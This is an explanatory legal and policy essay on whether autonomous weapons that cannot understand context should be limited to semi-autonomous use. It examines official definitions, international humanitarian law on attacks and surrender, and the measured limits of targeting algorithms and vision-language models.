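# Restricting autonomous weapons that cannot understand context to semi-autonomous use

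## What semi-autonomous means and what the law asks of an attack

An autonomous weapon is one that, once a person has activated it, selects and strikes targets without further human intervention. Such weapons predate artificial intelligence. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law protecting people in war, describes landmines as a crude example. Warship guns that can shoot down incoming missiles on their own also qualify. Apart from mines, most autonomous weapons in service fire at missiles, radars or warships, usually in places without civilians and with someone watching who can call off the strike. The ICRC sees these limits loosening as armies build AI into targeting and buy attack drones that can strike a wider range of targets in more kinds of places.

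About 30 countries and 165 non-governmental organisations have called for a pre-emptive ban on autonomous weapons, and the US government does not support one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress. A position between a ban and free use is to allow only semi-autonomous use, in which a weapon may search, track and steer by itself but strike only targets that a human has selected. The case for this restriction is clearest for weapons that match sensor data to a stored description and cannot understand that a soldier is surrendering or that a truck is full of refugees.

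### One munition in three settings

A loitering munition is a drone with a built-in warhead. It circles over an area and destroys itself by diving on a target. Suppose a commander sends one over a valley for forty minutes to look for enemy armoured vehicles. Its computer stores a target profile, which is a pattern of sensor readings such as shape, heat or radar signal, and the munition reacts when something below matches it.

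In the semi-autonomous setting, a match only puts a picture on an operator's screen. The operator looks at the vehicle, and perhaps at the people around it, and decides whether to select it as a target. The munition can then complete the attack without further input, even if the radio link drops. Ukraine's drones worked roughly this way in Operation Spiderweb, the June 2025 raid on airfields deep inside Russia. Operators picked the final targets, and the drones could correct their flight after losing the signal, according to *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 article in Just Security, an online journal of law and policy.

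In the supervised setting, the munition starts an attack when it finds a match. The operator can see which vehicle it is attacking and can stop the dive, but if the operator does nothing, the munition hits the vehicle. No person has selected the vehicle. The operator can only veto the attack, and how well that veto works depends on how many seconds and how much attention the operator has to use it.

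No one can veto a strike once supervision is lost, whether because jamming has cut the link or because one operator has launched fifty munitions at once. People then act only before activation, the moment after which the weapon can select and strike a target without further human action. Someone chose the valley, the forty-minute window and the target profile, but no one chose the specific vehicle that was hit, and the commander may never learn which one it was.

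The same airframe can often run in more than one of these settings, so the hardware alone may not show which label applies. The US company Anduril has marketed its Altius drones as operator-supervised, yet its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must make the final call on each target, Just Security notes. Outsiders can struggle to tell the settings apart. After a 2021 UN report described Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones attacking convoys and retreating fighters in Libya without a data link, some analysts concluded that the drones had been fully autonomous, which the manufacturer disputes. Israel's Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s, is less ambiguous because it detects and attacks enemy radars by itself. A restriction to semi-autonomous use therefore has to govern how a force uses its weapons as well as which weapons it buys.

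### How the official definitions draw the line

The fullest official definitions are in the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The 2012 text had "human operator", but Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that the change makes no practical difference because the revision defines an operator as a person. The Directive classes supervised weapons as a subset of autonomous ones, since an operator can step in and end an engagement but the weapon can attack without the operator's approval. A semi-autonomous weapon is one "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Much of the public debate describes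 the same scale as a human "in the loop" (semi-autonomous), "on the loop" (supervised) or "out of the loop".

A "specific target group" can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a particular model of tank. Otherwise, a commander could "select" every tank of one model in the valley, and the unsupervised munition would become semi-autonomous just by being relabelled. The boundary is still unclear in some cases. Just Security describes a swarm of drones launched at a tank formation that a reconnaissance flight saw twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. The Directive doesn't explicitly say whether the drones may hunt for them one by one. The better reading is that they may not, at least not as semi-autonomous weapons, because drones that cannot tell which tanks belonged to the formation are searching for a type of tank.

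US policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons, and the Directive does not require a human operator in the loop. It calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which the Congressional Research Service explains can mean judgment about how, when, where and why to employ a weapon, without manual control of it. Officials sometimes describe the Directive as stricter than it is. A Defense Department official told the news outlet NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the Directive a human operator has always been in the loop.

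The Pentagon may also change this wording soon, or may have changed it already. According to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, a presidential memorandum on 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the Directive and ordered a review every year after that. The update was still pending in July. Anyone applying the Directive should check whether the Pentagon has replaced the 2023 definitions.

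The ICRC also defines autonomous weapons as those that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. Sensor information that matches a generalised target profile triggers the strike. The definition covers simple devices as well as those that run on AI, and it includes mines, which the Directive leaves out.

States have not agreed on an international definition. They discuss the subject under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose members decide by consensus. The working draft before its expert group in 2025 described, in substance, a weapon combined with technology that can identify or select a target and engage it without human intervention in those tasks. All three texts classify a weapon by whether a person or a machine picks the target. They differ on borderline cases, most clearly mines.

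### Homing missiles and targeting software

The U.S. Department of Defense counts "fire and forget" missiles as semi-autonomous if the crew relies on tactics that maximise the probability that the seeker, the sensor in the missile's nose, will encounter only targets an operator selected. An anti-ship missile of this kind finds its own way to a ship. Its seeker may switch on late in the flight, when the crew can no longer intervene, and lock on to what it finds in its "acquisition basket", the area in which it can detect a target. The human therefore selects the target by aiming and timing the shot so that the seeker should find nothing else there.

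How well that works depends on the shot. A missile flying 100 kilometres at 280 metres a second takes about six minutes, in which time a ship making 30 knots can move about 5.5 kilometres. If the crew has no later report of the ship's position, the seeker has to search that far in every direction and could select a ferry inside the circle. The operator has selected the ship if the sea is empty and the position report is fresh, but in a crowded strait with an old report, the missile is picking one ship out of several and the semi-autonomous label no longer fits. The unsupervised loitering munition is much further along the same scale, because it has forty minutes to search a whole valley and no vehicle was known at the start. The ICRC likewise leaves out weapons whose autonomy consists only in navigating or in "locking on" to pre-defined targets. Time and area vary by degrees, but the definitions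 also depend on whether anyone had a particular target in mind at launch, which is closer to a yes-or-no question.

Software that only recommends targets falls outside the definitions because it applies no force. A program may rank two hundred buildings for a staff officer, but a person still has to act on the list before a strike happens. The ICRC therefore treats such decision-support tools separately, and Directive 3000.09 does not apply to systems that are not weapon systems. If engineers connect the program to launchers so that a high enough ranking triggers a strike, the combination is an autonomous weapon.

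Some want to redraw this boundary. CSIS argues for treating the software that links detection to strike as a weapon system in its own right. The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would extend the Directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The worry behind the bill is fair, since an officer who clicks through a list may add very little judgment. But that is a flaw in how the officer approves the list, and widening the definition of "weapon" would not by itself fix it.

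### The rules on attack

International humanitarian law (IHL) governs conduct in armed conflict, including who and what a force may attack. The relevant rules are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. The United States has never ratified it but accepts many of its rules as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the treaty. Article 49(1) defines an attack as any act of violence against the adversary, whether offensive or defensive, so the same rules apply to a ship's defensive gun and a drone that hunts tanks.

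Article 48 sets out the basic rule of distinction, which requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants, and between civilian objects and military objectives, and to direct their operations only against military objectives. Under Article 52(2), an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time".

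An object can be a military objective by its nature, location, purpose or use. A tank or a warship is one by nature, because its character is military. A bridge on the only supply road may be one by location. Purpose means intended future use, as with a hotel that an army is about to turn into a headquarters. Use means present use, as with a school from which soldiers are firing. The second part of the test applies to all four, so a burnt-out tank will normally fail it because hitting the tank again would gain nothing.

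The Protocol protects people according to their status and conduct. Article 51(2) forbids attacks on civilians, and Article 51(3) removes that protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. Article 41 protects anyone who is *hors de combat*, or out of the fight. This covers people who are in enemy hands, who clearly express an intention to surrender, or who cannot defend themselves because of wounds or sickness, provided they commit no hostile act and do not try to escape. It also covers anyone the attacker should recognise, in the circumstances, as out of the fight, so a commander who relied on a sensor that cannot register a white flag would have no obvious excuse. In case of doubt, Article 50(1) requires the attacker to treat a person as a civilian, and Article 52(3) creates a similar presumption for objects with a normally civilian function, such as houses, schools and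 places of worship.

Article 51(4) bans indiscriminate attacks. These include attacks not directed at a specific military objective, and attacks with weapons that cannot be directed at one or whose effects cannot be limited as the Protocol requires. The ICRC applies a related customary ban to some autonomous weapons themselves, because using a system amounts to firing without knowing what it will hit if its users cannot understand, predict or explain what it will do.

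An attack on a valid military objective can still be unlawful. The proportionality rule in Article 51(5)(b) prohibits an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians and civilian objects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Under the duties of precaution in Article 57, people who plan or decide upon an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is lawful, and must choose means and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. They must also warn civilians whom the attack may affect, unless circumstances do not permit. Article 57(2)(b) requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective, that it has special protection, or that the harm would be disproportionate.

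Views differ on when an attack with an autonomous weapon begins. The ICRC puts the start at activation, because the law addresses humans and no human is making the assessment after that point. On this view, whoever releases the munition over the valley must judge in advance the lawfulness of every strike it could make anywhere in the area during the forty minutes, allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes. The duty to cancel an attack also becomes harder to apply. An operator who is watching can call off the dive when a bus pulls up beside the tank, but if nobody is watching, the bus cannot become apparent to anyone. A defender of autonomous weapons can fairly reply that nobody can recall an artillery shell either, and that Article 57 demands only what is feasible. But a shell is in the air for only about a minute, and the gunners have already chosen where it will land.

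### Context

The rules differ in how far they depend on facts that can change between activation and strike.

| Rule in Additional Protocol I | What can change after activation |
|---|---|
| Military objective by nature, Art. 52(2) | Little. A tank stays a tank, though the enemy may lose it to friendly forces or another strike may already have wrecked it. |
| Military objective by location, purpose or use, Art. 52(2) | Soldiers leave the school. A truck unloads ammunition and takes on refugees. |
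| People out of the fight, Art. 41 | A soldier surrenders or collapses from a wound, within seconds. |
| Civilians taking part in fighting, Art. 51(3) | A civilian stops fighting and regains protection. |
| Presumptions in doubt, Arts. 50(1) and 52(3) | Something happens that casts doubt on an earlier identification. |
| Indiscriminate attacks, Art. 51(4) | The design is mostly fixed, unless the software goes on learning. The surroundings can still move outside what the user foresaw. |
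| Proportionality, Art. 51(5)(b) | Civilians arrive. The front moves on and the military advantage shrinks. |
| Precautions, Art. 57 | New information calls for a fresh check or a cancellation. |

Most entries in the right-hand column concern context, meaning the facts outside the target profile that determine whether a strike is lawful, such as surrender, an object's current use or the presence of civilians nearby. A weapon that cannot understand context may be excellent at finding tanks, but it cannot take these facts into account. A human has to do so, either by checking them before each strike or by predicting, when the weapon is activated, what they will be at the time of the strike.

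The ICRC concludes that autonomous weapons are tolerable only against targets whose legal classification will probably not change before the strike, which in practice suggests military objectives by nature. As the proportionality row shows, this restriction is not enough, because the number of people next to the tank in the valley may rise from zero to thirty during an afternoon in which the tank remains a military objective.

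Human approval does not remove all the uncertainty either. A person looking at a screen may be unable to see who is inside a truck, and the situation can change while the weapon dives. But with approval, someone has to predict only what will happen between the decision and the impact, rather than over forty minutes, and the person making that decision can interpret a white flag.

The question is whether a weapon that can match a target profile but cannot understand context should strike only after human approval, meaning that a person has decided before the strike that the weapon may attack this particular target. If that should be the general rule, the next question is whether a state may make exceptions that let such a weapon strike within stated limits without approval of each target. To justify an exception, someone would have to show that, given the targets, the place, the duration and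 the weapon's measured performance, context matters so little that a commander can responsibly settle the legal questions when activating the weapon.

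## Finding out what a targeting algorithm can tell about a scene

How much a commander has to decide at activation depends on what the weapon can determine on its own in the air. The loitering munition over the valley processes a camera image in a series of steps before it dives, and each step discards some of the information.

### From sensor to strike

A targeting algorithm works from what a sensor records, which may be light, heat, radar echoes or some other physical signal. Suppose a munition's camera covers a stretch of valley 400 metres wide, and its software shrinks the picture to 640 pixels across. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on military footage at this size. Each pixel then covers about 60 centimetres of ground, so a seven-metre tank is eleven pixels long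 and a soldier's raised arm is one pixel. The munition can fly lower or zoom in for more detail, but then its camera takes in less of what surrounds the tank.

In the next step, detection, the software draws boxes around the parts of the picture that probably contain an object. In a simple system, the later steps ignore everything outside the boxes. The software takes account of people standing beside the tank only if engineers have built it to look for people as well.

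Inside each box, a neural network computes features, which are numbers describing edges, shapes, textures or patterns of heat. In a weapon that homes in on radars, the features may be only the frequency and timing of the radar's pulses. A network for camera images learns its features from labelled examples, so the labels limit what it can learn. *Self-Supervised Real-Time Tracking of Military Vehicles in Low-FPS UAV Footage* (2025) sorts vehicles in drone videos from Telegram, X and YouTube into three classes: heavily armoured, lightly armoured or unarmoured, and trucks. A fuel truck and a general-purpose army truck get the same label, and no label covers what a truck is carrying or who is driving it.

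The software uses the features to calculate a classification score for each label, usually between 0 and 1. A score of 0.95 for "tank" means that the pattern strongly resembles the tanks in the training pictures. Engineers can treat the score as a 95% probability only if they have compared scores with outcomes in similar conditions. Even then, the probability covers only whether the object is a tank and not whether striking it is lawful.

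Someone also has to choose the threshold, the score above which the weapon acts. A higher threshold spares more civilian vehicles but misses more tanks. The threshold deals only with doubt about the label, so it is not equivalent to the legal presumptions that apply in cases of doubt. For example, a school can score 0.99 as a school whether or not soldiers are firing from its windows.

The software then links matches in successive video frames into a track, so that the weapon follows one vehicle instead of reacting to each frame separately. Requiring a match in several frames removes many random errors. It removes far fewer systematic errors, because a farm truck that resembles a troop carrier from above will probably still resemble one in the next frame. A track can add some context, such as the vehicle's speed and direction, but it begins when the camera first picks up the vehicle, so it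 doesn't include where the vehicle was before then.

In the last step, the munition steers towards the tracked object and strikes it. If the crew climbs out with their hands up during the dive, the score for "tank" stays high because the tank has not changed.

### Legal facts and visible cues

A target profile works best when nearly everything that matches it is a lawful target. The ICRC gives the example of a weapon triggered by the sound, shape and direction of travel of one type of enemy submarine, which a merchant ship is unlikely to match. On land, even an object that matches the profile of a tank may not be a lawful target.

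| Target | Cues a sensor may pick up | Facts the cues can leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Tank | Hull, gun barrel, tracks, engine heat | Whether the crew has surrendered or abandoned it, which side holds it, who is standing nearby |
| Troop carrier | Armoured hull, wheels or tracks | Whether it is carrying soldiers, prisoners or the wounded |
| Requisitioned truck | The outline of an ordinary truck | Whether the army is using it at this moment |
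| Wounded soldier | Body heat, uniform, a person lying down | Whether the soldier is defenceless or has taken cover to shoot |
| Surrendering soldier | Raised arms, a dropped weapon, a white cloth | Whether the gesture means surrender, and whether it is sincere |
| Armed civilian | A person, a metal object the size of a rifle | Whether the person is taking a direct part in the fighting |

The requisitioned truck, a civilian vehicle that an army has borrowed, is the hardest of the vehicles to classify because its status depends on its current use. The ICRC warns that a weapon set to target such trucks carries a high risk of striking similar ones in which civilians are fleeing. More training pictures would not help much, because the army's truck and the civilians' truck may be the same model, or even the same truck on different days.

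The gap is even wider for people. In *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (2015), the philosopher Robert Sparrow suggests that a machine might pick out enemy troops by finding every heat source the size of a human body within half a metre of a radar reflection typical of a firearm. That rule would also pick out armed farmers and guards. Article 36, a British non-profit that scrutinises weapons, argues in its 2019 policy note *Targeting people* that detecting a firearm cannot make the person handling it a valid target, even in combination with clothing, gestures, height and location. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. The thief is taking a direct part in hostilities if the aim is to help the enemy, but not if it is to sell the weapons for personal gain, and video of the theft could be identical in both cases.

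The cameras and software therefore lose some facts, as when the software shrinks the picture until a raised arm is a single pixel. Better cameras and software can recover these facts. Others, such as a thief's motive, were never in the signal and could reach the weapon only from another source, such as an intelligence report or a person who knows the area. Whether a commander can supply them in time affects who should approve the strike.

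### The surrender problem

Sparrow accepts that machines can tell a tank from a civilian car, and that a machine could in principle recognise surrender, since people can. But the software has to detect what people are doing as well as what they are, including whether soldiers have dropped their weapons, left cover and put their hands up. A soldier laying down a rifle may move much like one about to aim it. Signals of surrender also vary between countries and between kinds of unit. Even the white flag is ambiguous. By the ICRC's account, Belgium and France treat it as a sign of surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a request to negotiate.

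Sparrow argues that because the signals vary, recognising surrender means recognising three intentions. The soldiers intend to stop fighting and put themselves in the enemy's hands. They intend the enemy to see that they have stopped. They also intend to make this so plain that an attacker who failed to see it would be negligent or unreasonable. The third intention matters because surrender works like a declaration. If the soldiers mean it, giving the signal in the right circumstances changes them from lawful targets into protected people.

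Soldiers can also fake surrender in order to attack, which is a form of perfidy, the abuse of an enemy's trust in the laws of war. If a weapon spared everyone with raised hands, troops could raise their hands until it flew off and then resume firing, but a weapon that ignored the gesture would kill people whom the law protects. Sparrow adds in a footnote that a munition cannot take prisoners, so troops might surrender to it sincerely, wait for a while and, if no one came to collect them, be within their rights to fight again. If armies then treated every surrender to a machine as a trick, real surrenders would become more dangerous.

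Sparrow sets out three possible standards for how well a machine must recognise surrender, and does not choose between them. The machine could do as well as soldiers actually do in the field, as well as they would if they made every reasonable effort, or almost perfectly. Supporters of autonomous weapons can make a good case for the first standard, because a machine that did better than real soldiers would save lives. But Sparrow gives no figure for how often soldiers fail to recognise surrender, and without one even the lowest standard is hard to apply. The second standard is closest to Article 41, which is based on what the attacker *should* recognise, and an army owes a surrendering enemy no less when it sends a machine instead of soldiers.

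The workarounds have drawbacks. A weapon could be limited to attacking unmanned systems, but that would remove most of its military use. It could attack only troops who are firing, but troops would learn to stop when it came near, and doing so would not be deceptive. Sparrow also considers having every unit carry a "surrender beacon", an electronic signal that a machine could not misread. Article 36 objects to fixes of this kind in general because they shift the burden onto people in the danger zone to show that they are not targets. A wounded soldier without a working beacon would be worse off than before.

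The problem grows with the time a weapon spends operating on its own. Sparrow distinguishes weapons on a "tight leash", which have little opportunity to act independently between release and impact, from those on a long one. The munition over the valley is on a long leash, and many people could try to surrender while it circles. The problem arises less often with a weapon that attacks only tanks than with one that attacks people, but tank crews may also try to surrender.

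### Performance on aerial and battlefield images

The basic steps of the chain are also less reliable than tidy demonstrations suggest. Liezenga and colleagues tested eight families of off-the-shelf detectors on 3,316 frames of footage from military sites in France and Norway. The footage included snow, rain, trees and distant objects. They scored the detectors by average precision, which is lower when a detector misses objects or raises false alarms. The best detector scored 29.3% when a box counted as correct if it overlapped the true one by at least half. For small objects filmed from the air, no detector scored above 10% on a stricter version of the measure.

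An army could field detectors that score higher than these. None of those tested had trained on the military footage, and some boxes lost points only because they left out a gun barrel. But the task was also easier than targeting, because the researchers merged tanks, cars and buses into a single class, "vehicle", and noted that a human would still have to judge the threat.

Training a detector on military vehicles helps a great deal, at least while the vehicles look as they did in training. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (Stein, Eker and colleagues, 2026), from the Dutch research organisation TNO, describes a detector trained on 360 pictures of 15 types of military vehicle. Its average precision was 86.6 out of 100 for uncamouflaged vehicles and 56.8 for camouflaged ones. It scored 54.1 on vehicles covered with foliage, 60.4 on those under netting, and 75.4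 on those with camouflage designed to work against several kinds of sensor. Most of the pictures were close-ups from the ground in which the vehicle was still easy to see. The detector mainly had trouble distinguishing similar types when branches or nets covered the details that set them apart. Using AI to add camouflage to some of the training pictures raised the overall score for camouflaged vehicles to 69.9, still about 17 points below the uncamouflaged result.

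Even without deliberate changes, footage can vary enough to sharply change a classifier's accuracy. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) tested one classifier on 289 vehicle images from three public videos of the war in Ukraine. It was right 81% of the time on the first video, 45% on the second and 88% on the third. An army that had tested it only on the third video would have greatly overestimated its accuracy on the second.

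An enemy can deliberately look for weaknesses in a targeting algorithm. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) describes a method for restyling vehicles in images to match nearby grass, buildings or water while keeping their shape, so that detectors miss them. The ICRC lists spoofing, hacking and decoys among the reasons autonomous weapons are inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime.

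Legally, the type of error the software makes matters more than its overall score. Missing a camouflaged tank is a military loss, and striking a dummy tank in an empty field wastes a munition. The error that kills civilians is classifying a protected vehicle or person as a target, and none of the figures above measures how often that happens. Stein and colleagues tested whether software could tell types of military vehicle apart, and Liezenga and colleagues did not separate military from civilian vehicles. Buyers shown a high accuracy figure should ask how many civilian vehicles, such as tractors, buses and delivery vans, were in the test.

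### Whether newer models can read the scene

All this concerns software that recognises objects. Vision-language models, which take in pictures and answer questions about them in words, can do more. Their abilities give some reason to doubt the premise that a targeting algorithm cannot understand context.

The broadest recent test on drone images, *Drone-PUR* (Wu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), gave 22 such models more than 18,000 multiple-choice questions. In one, a model has to explain why all the ducks are in the pond, using the fences, the layout and the signs of human activity. On questions about what activity or situation a picture shows, the best model scored 78.66% and people scored 97.39%. Each of these questions had five options, so guessing would give 20%, and the models were plainly inferring something from the scene. They did far worse at judging positions and directions, including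 which way a vehicle or pedestrian was facing. The best model scored 36.41% on those questions and people scored 95.59%, where guessing would give 25%.

A weapon's task would be harder than the test in one respect, because the weapon would not be given five options that include the right answer. But stronger models have come out since those in the test, and the gap may already be narrower. It would be wrong to treat "cannot understand context" as a permanent fact about machines.

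A model can recognise a gesture without choosing the right response to it. *SafeGesture* (Kim, Afroogh and Jiao, 2026) combined photographs of six hand gestures with eight settings, such as a building site, a road and a hospital ward, and asked five models what a safety system should do. GPT-4o named the gesture correctly 98.4% of the time but chose the right response only 53.3% of the time. A rule that ignored the picture and always gave the most common answer for each setting would have scored 58.3%. Telling the models which gesture was shown raised their scores by at most 3.2 percentage points, so recognising the gesture was not the main difficulty.

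For a quarter of the items, the right response was that the evidence was insufficient and a human should check. Three of the models never gave that answer, and a fourth gave it 16 times in 4,800. GPT-4o gave it about as often as it should have. These are older models, and the researchers and their colleagues decided the right answers for only 48 combinations of gesture and setting. Some of those answers are debatable. Still, a weapon that rarely flags uncertain cases is poorly suited to following a law that protects people when there is doubt.

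Targeting algorithms can also mistake harmless objects for hostile ones that look similar. *Engagement-Aware Agentic Pursuit-Evasion* (Acharya, Goyette and colleagues, 2026) simulated a team of defending robots directed by a vision-language model, which received a picture of each approaching object. Some objects were hostile drones, and the others were birds or harmless civilian drones. Over 240 games, the three models tested sent defenders after at most one bird. But one of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sent defenders after civilian drones 134 times in 80 games. It gave a fluent reason each time, including when it correctly called one civilian drone harmless and when it wrongly judged another hostile. The pictures were clean reference images, free of blur, distance and bad light, so the models would probably make more mistakes with a real camera.

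The weapon's onboard computer also limits the size of the model. A model with eight billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, needs about four gigabytes of memory if engineers compress each parameter to four bits, and a small onboard computer can hold that. The largest model that Wu and colleagues ran locally has 235 billion parameters and would need well over 100 gigabytes. On their questions about situations, models with two to nine billion parameters scored between about 46% and 68%. Extra training on drone images raised the eight-billion-parameter model's overall score by more than 17 points, but its score on those questions by only about two. Speed also matters, because a munition diving at 50 metres a second covers 100 metres while a model takes two seconds to answer.

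The weapon could instead send its pictures to a larger model in a data centre. This requires a radio link, which could usually carry the pictures to a person as well. The model may process them faster than a person and can handle fifty munitions at once, but the weapon would lose the ability to work under jamming, which is one of the main reasons for making it autonomous.

Small, distant objects force a further compromise between detail and context. *DroneGround* (2026) uses a vision-language model to describe what a drone is carrying. The payload was much harder to make out when the model was given the whole frame, so a detector first finds the drone and passes on an enlarged crop. A weapon that did the same with a truck would get a better view of the truck but lose most of the road, the crowd and the building beside it. Designers could supply both views, but that would take more computing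 and more time.

Current models can infer some context, sometimes a good deal of it, but on this evidence they are not reliable enough at it for a weapon to depend on them. The versions most likely to fit inside a weapon also tend to be weaker.

### A small error rate among many civilian vehicles

Suppose the software is far better than in these tests, detecting 99% of military vehicles and wrongly flagging only 1% of the others. Suppose also that 20 of every 1,000 vehicles that pass through the valley are military.

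The algorithm flags an average of 19.8 military vehicles and 9.8 civilian vehicles, which is 1% of the 980 civilian vehicles. If the weapon strikes everything the algorithm flags, 9.8 / (9.8 + 19.8), or 33%, of the strikes would be false engagements, meaning strikes triggered by a person or object that was not a lawful target.

The result surprises people because they take "99%" to be the share of strikes that are correct, when it is the share of vehicles classified correctly. Civilian vehicles outnumber military ones by 49 to 1 here, so wrongly flagging a small fraction of them leads to about half as many strikes as correctly flagging nearly all the military ones. In general, if *p* is the share of vehicles that are military, *d* the detection rate and *f* the rate of false flags, the share of strikes that are wrong is *f*(1 − *p*) / [*f*(1 − *p*) + *dp*].

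With the same software, the share of strikes that are wrong depends heavily on *p*. If 200 of the 1,000 vehicles are military, about 4% of the strikes are wrong, compared with 83% if only two are. To keep wrong strikes to 1% in the original valley, the system could flag no more than about one civilian vehicle in 4,900, and proving that its rate is that low takes thousands of trials.

The sum also overstates the weapon's accuracy, because it counts every strike on a military vehicle as correct, including one on a crew that has just surrendered. In the ICRC's view, activating such a weapon where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger strikes amounts to an indiscriminate attack, so a 1% error rate would not justify the commander's use of it in this valley.

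### Judging the system for a task and a place

A certificate that an algorithm "understands context" would therefore mean very little by itself. The same classifier scored 88% on one Ukrainian video and 45% on another. The facts an algorithm has to establish also depend on its task. A weapon hunting submarines in deep water rarely has to interpret a gesture, while one hunting trucks has to identify who is using them. The share of wrong strikes depends on how many civilians are nearby, which can differ between two ends of a valley or between an ordinary weekday and a market day. The enemy can also change the algorithm's accuracy overnight with netting and paint.

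An assessor can reach a verdict only for a particular system doing a stated task in a stated place. The system understands enough context if the answers to these questions hold up together, and a good answer to one cannot make up for a bad answer to another:

- Which facts decide whether a strike here would be lawful, and which of them could change after activation?
- Can the weapon's sensors pick up each of those facts at the distance, height and light in which it will strike?
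- How often does the system get them right on footage from this kind of place, including camouflage, decoys and partly hidden targets?
- How many protected people and objects here resemble the target, and what share of strikes would be wrong as a result?
- When the evidence is unclear, does the system hold fire, and how often did it do so in tests?
- Did the tests use the version that will actually fly, on its own computer and in the seconds available?

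## Deciding whether a human should approve every target

A commander could try to judge every possible target before launch. The case for having a person approve each target as it appears runs as follows:

1. Whether an attack is lawful depends on context, such as whether a crew has surrendered or how many civilians are standing nearby.
2. The weapon cannot judge context.
3. The person who activates the weapon cannot judge it in advance, because nobody yet knows what the weapon will strike, or where, or when.
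4. So a person must approve each target before the strike.

The argument holds for most targets on land, but it does not justify a rule without exceptions, because a commander can sometimes judge the context in advance.

### Testing the premises

How much context matters depends on the target. A missile flying at a warship has no crew who might surrender and no civilian use, so the sailors mainly need to know that it is a missile and that no airliner is behind it. On land, the decision to attack nearly always depends heavily on context, but at sea or in the air it can depend on one or two facts.

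A weapon's ability to judge context is also partly a matter of degree. Article 57 requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, divides that duty into four tasks: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding whether the target is legally a military objective, and confirming that the object about to be hit is the one that was assessed. The radar-hunting Harpy does some of this work. Before launch, people decide that enemy air-defence radars are lawful targets, load a library of their signals and set how closely a signal must match. In the air, the Harpy compares the signals it picks up with the library and selects one radar. This leaves little to judge about the radar itself, because the signal that reveals it also identifies it as military.

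Sari contrasts the Harpy with the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb that recognises targets in camera images. Suppose an army sent a SPICE-250 to search an area for air-defence vehicles and artillery. The bomb would classify each vehicle by learned visual features rather than by the facts that matter legally, so the result would depend on how reliably appearance indicates those facts. A weapon that cannot understand context can therefore still do part of the verification. At least for now, it cannot do the rest, which requires understanding context. If later weapons can do that reliably, the case for restricting them to semi-autonomous use weakens.

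The argument also depends on the unstated premise that the person approving the strike will know more than the weapon does. An operator who gets the same blurred picture and ten seconds to decide may add nothing, and operators tend to accept a machine's suggestions too readily. Approval is worth requiring only if the operator contributes information or judgement that the weapon lacks.

Most of the legal dispute concerns the remaining premise, that nobody can judge the context in advance.

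### When an attack begins

The ICRC holds that an attack begins when someone activates the weapon, so the commander must judge every possible strike in advance. It counts each engagement of a target as a separate attack. It cites mines as a precedent, because a 1996 protocol to the CCW applies several of the rules on attacks from the moment soldiers lay a mine, rather than when someone steps on it.

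The ICRC acknowledges that others disagree. Some lawyers place the start when the weapon selects a target, and others when it releases force.

The ICRC holds that a commander must normally weigh the military value of each possible strike against the harm that strike would do to civilians. It allows a commander to consider several strikes together only if they belong to one limited operation, such as using munitions to destroy a group of radars and open a way through an enemy's air defences.

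The ICRC's view does not imply that a human must approve every target. A commander does not need to know which object the weapon will strike if every object it could strike is a lawful target and every possible strike would be proportionate. This is hard to assess in advance because the situation could turn out in many ways, but the commander can reduce the possibilities by limiting the area, the time, the type of target and the number of strikes. The ICRC itself says the advance assessment is possible only under strict constraints, and it asks states to impose them. It also allows for weapons that nobody can stop after launch, provided they destroy or disable themselves when they no longer serve their purpose. A rule that a human must approve every target would forbid such weapons.

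The duty of precautions can still require approval in a particular case. The ICRC argues that an attacker cannot excuse a failure to protect civilians by saying that the autonomous weapon was too fast for anyone to intervene. If the attacker could feasibly have used another weapon that let a person intervene and so reduced the harm, the law may require that weapon. In the valley, this reasoning favours the semi-autonomous setting if the radio link works and an operator is free to watch the screen.

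Sari rejects the ICRC's account of timing. Article 57 requires verifying "the objectives to be attacked", which Sari takes to mean specific people and objects. Knowing that rocket launchers are military objectives does not establish that the object on camera is a rocket launcher rather than a lorry. When the munition is activated, it has not yet found anything, so no one can finish verifying its target. The duty to verify therefore continues until the munition has picked out a vehicle.

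If Sari is right, humans cannot complete the legal assessment before activating an autonomous weapon, and they are no longer involved afterward. A rule that only humans may make legal assessments would therefore make every autonomous weapon unlawful. Sari notes that the legal scholars Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti accept that result, while the ICRC and most states do not. Sari would let machines do some of the verification, arguing that nothing in Article 57 reserves it for humans. For example, a weapon that holds fire whenever a match is weak implements the rule that doubtful objects count as civilian.

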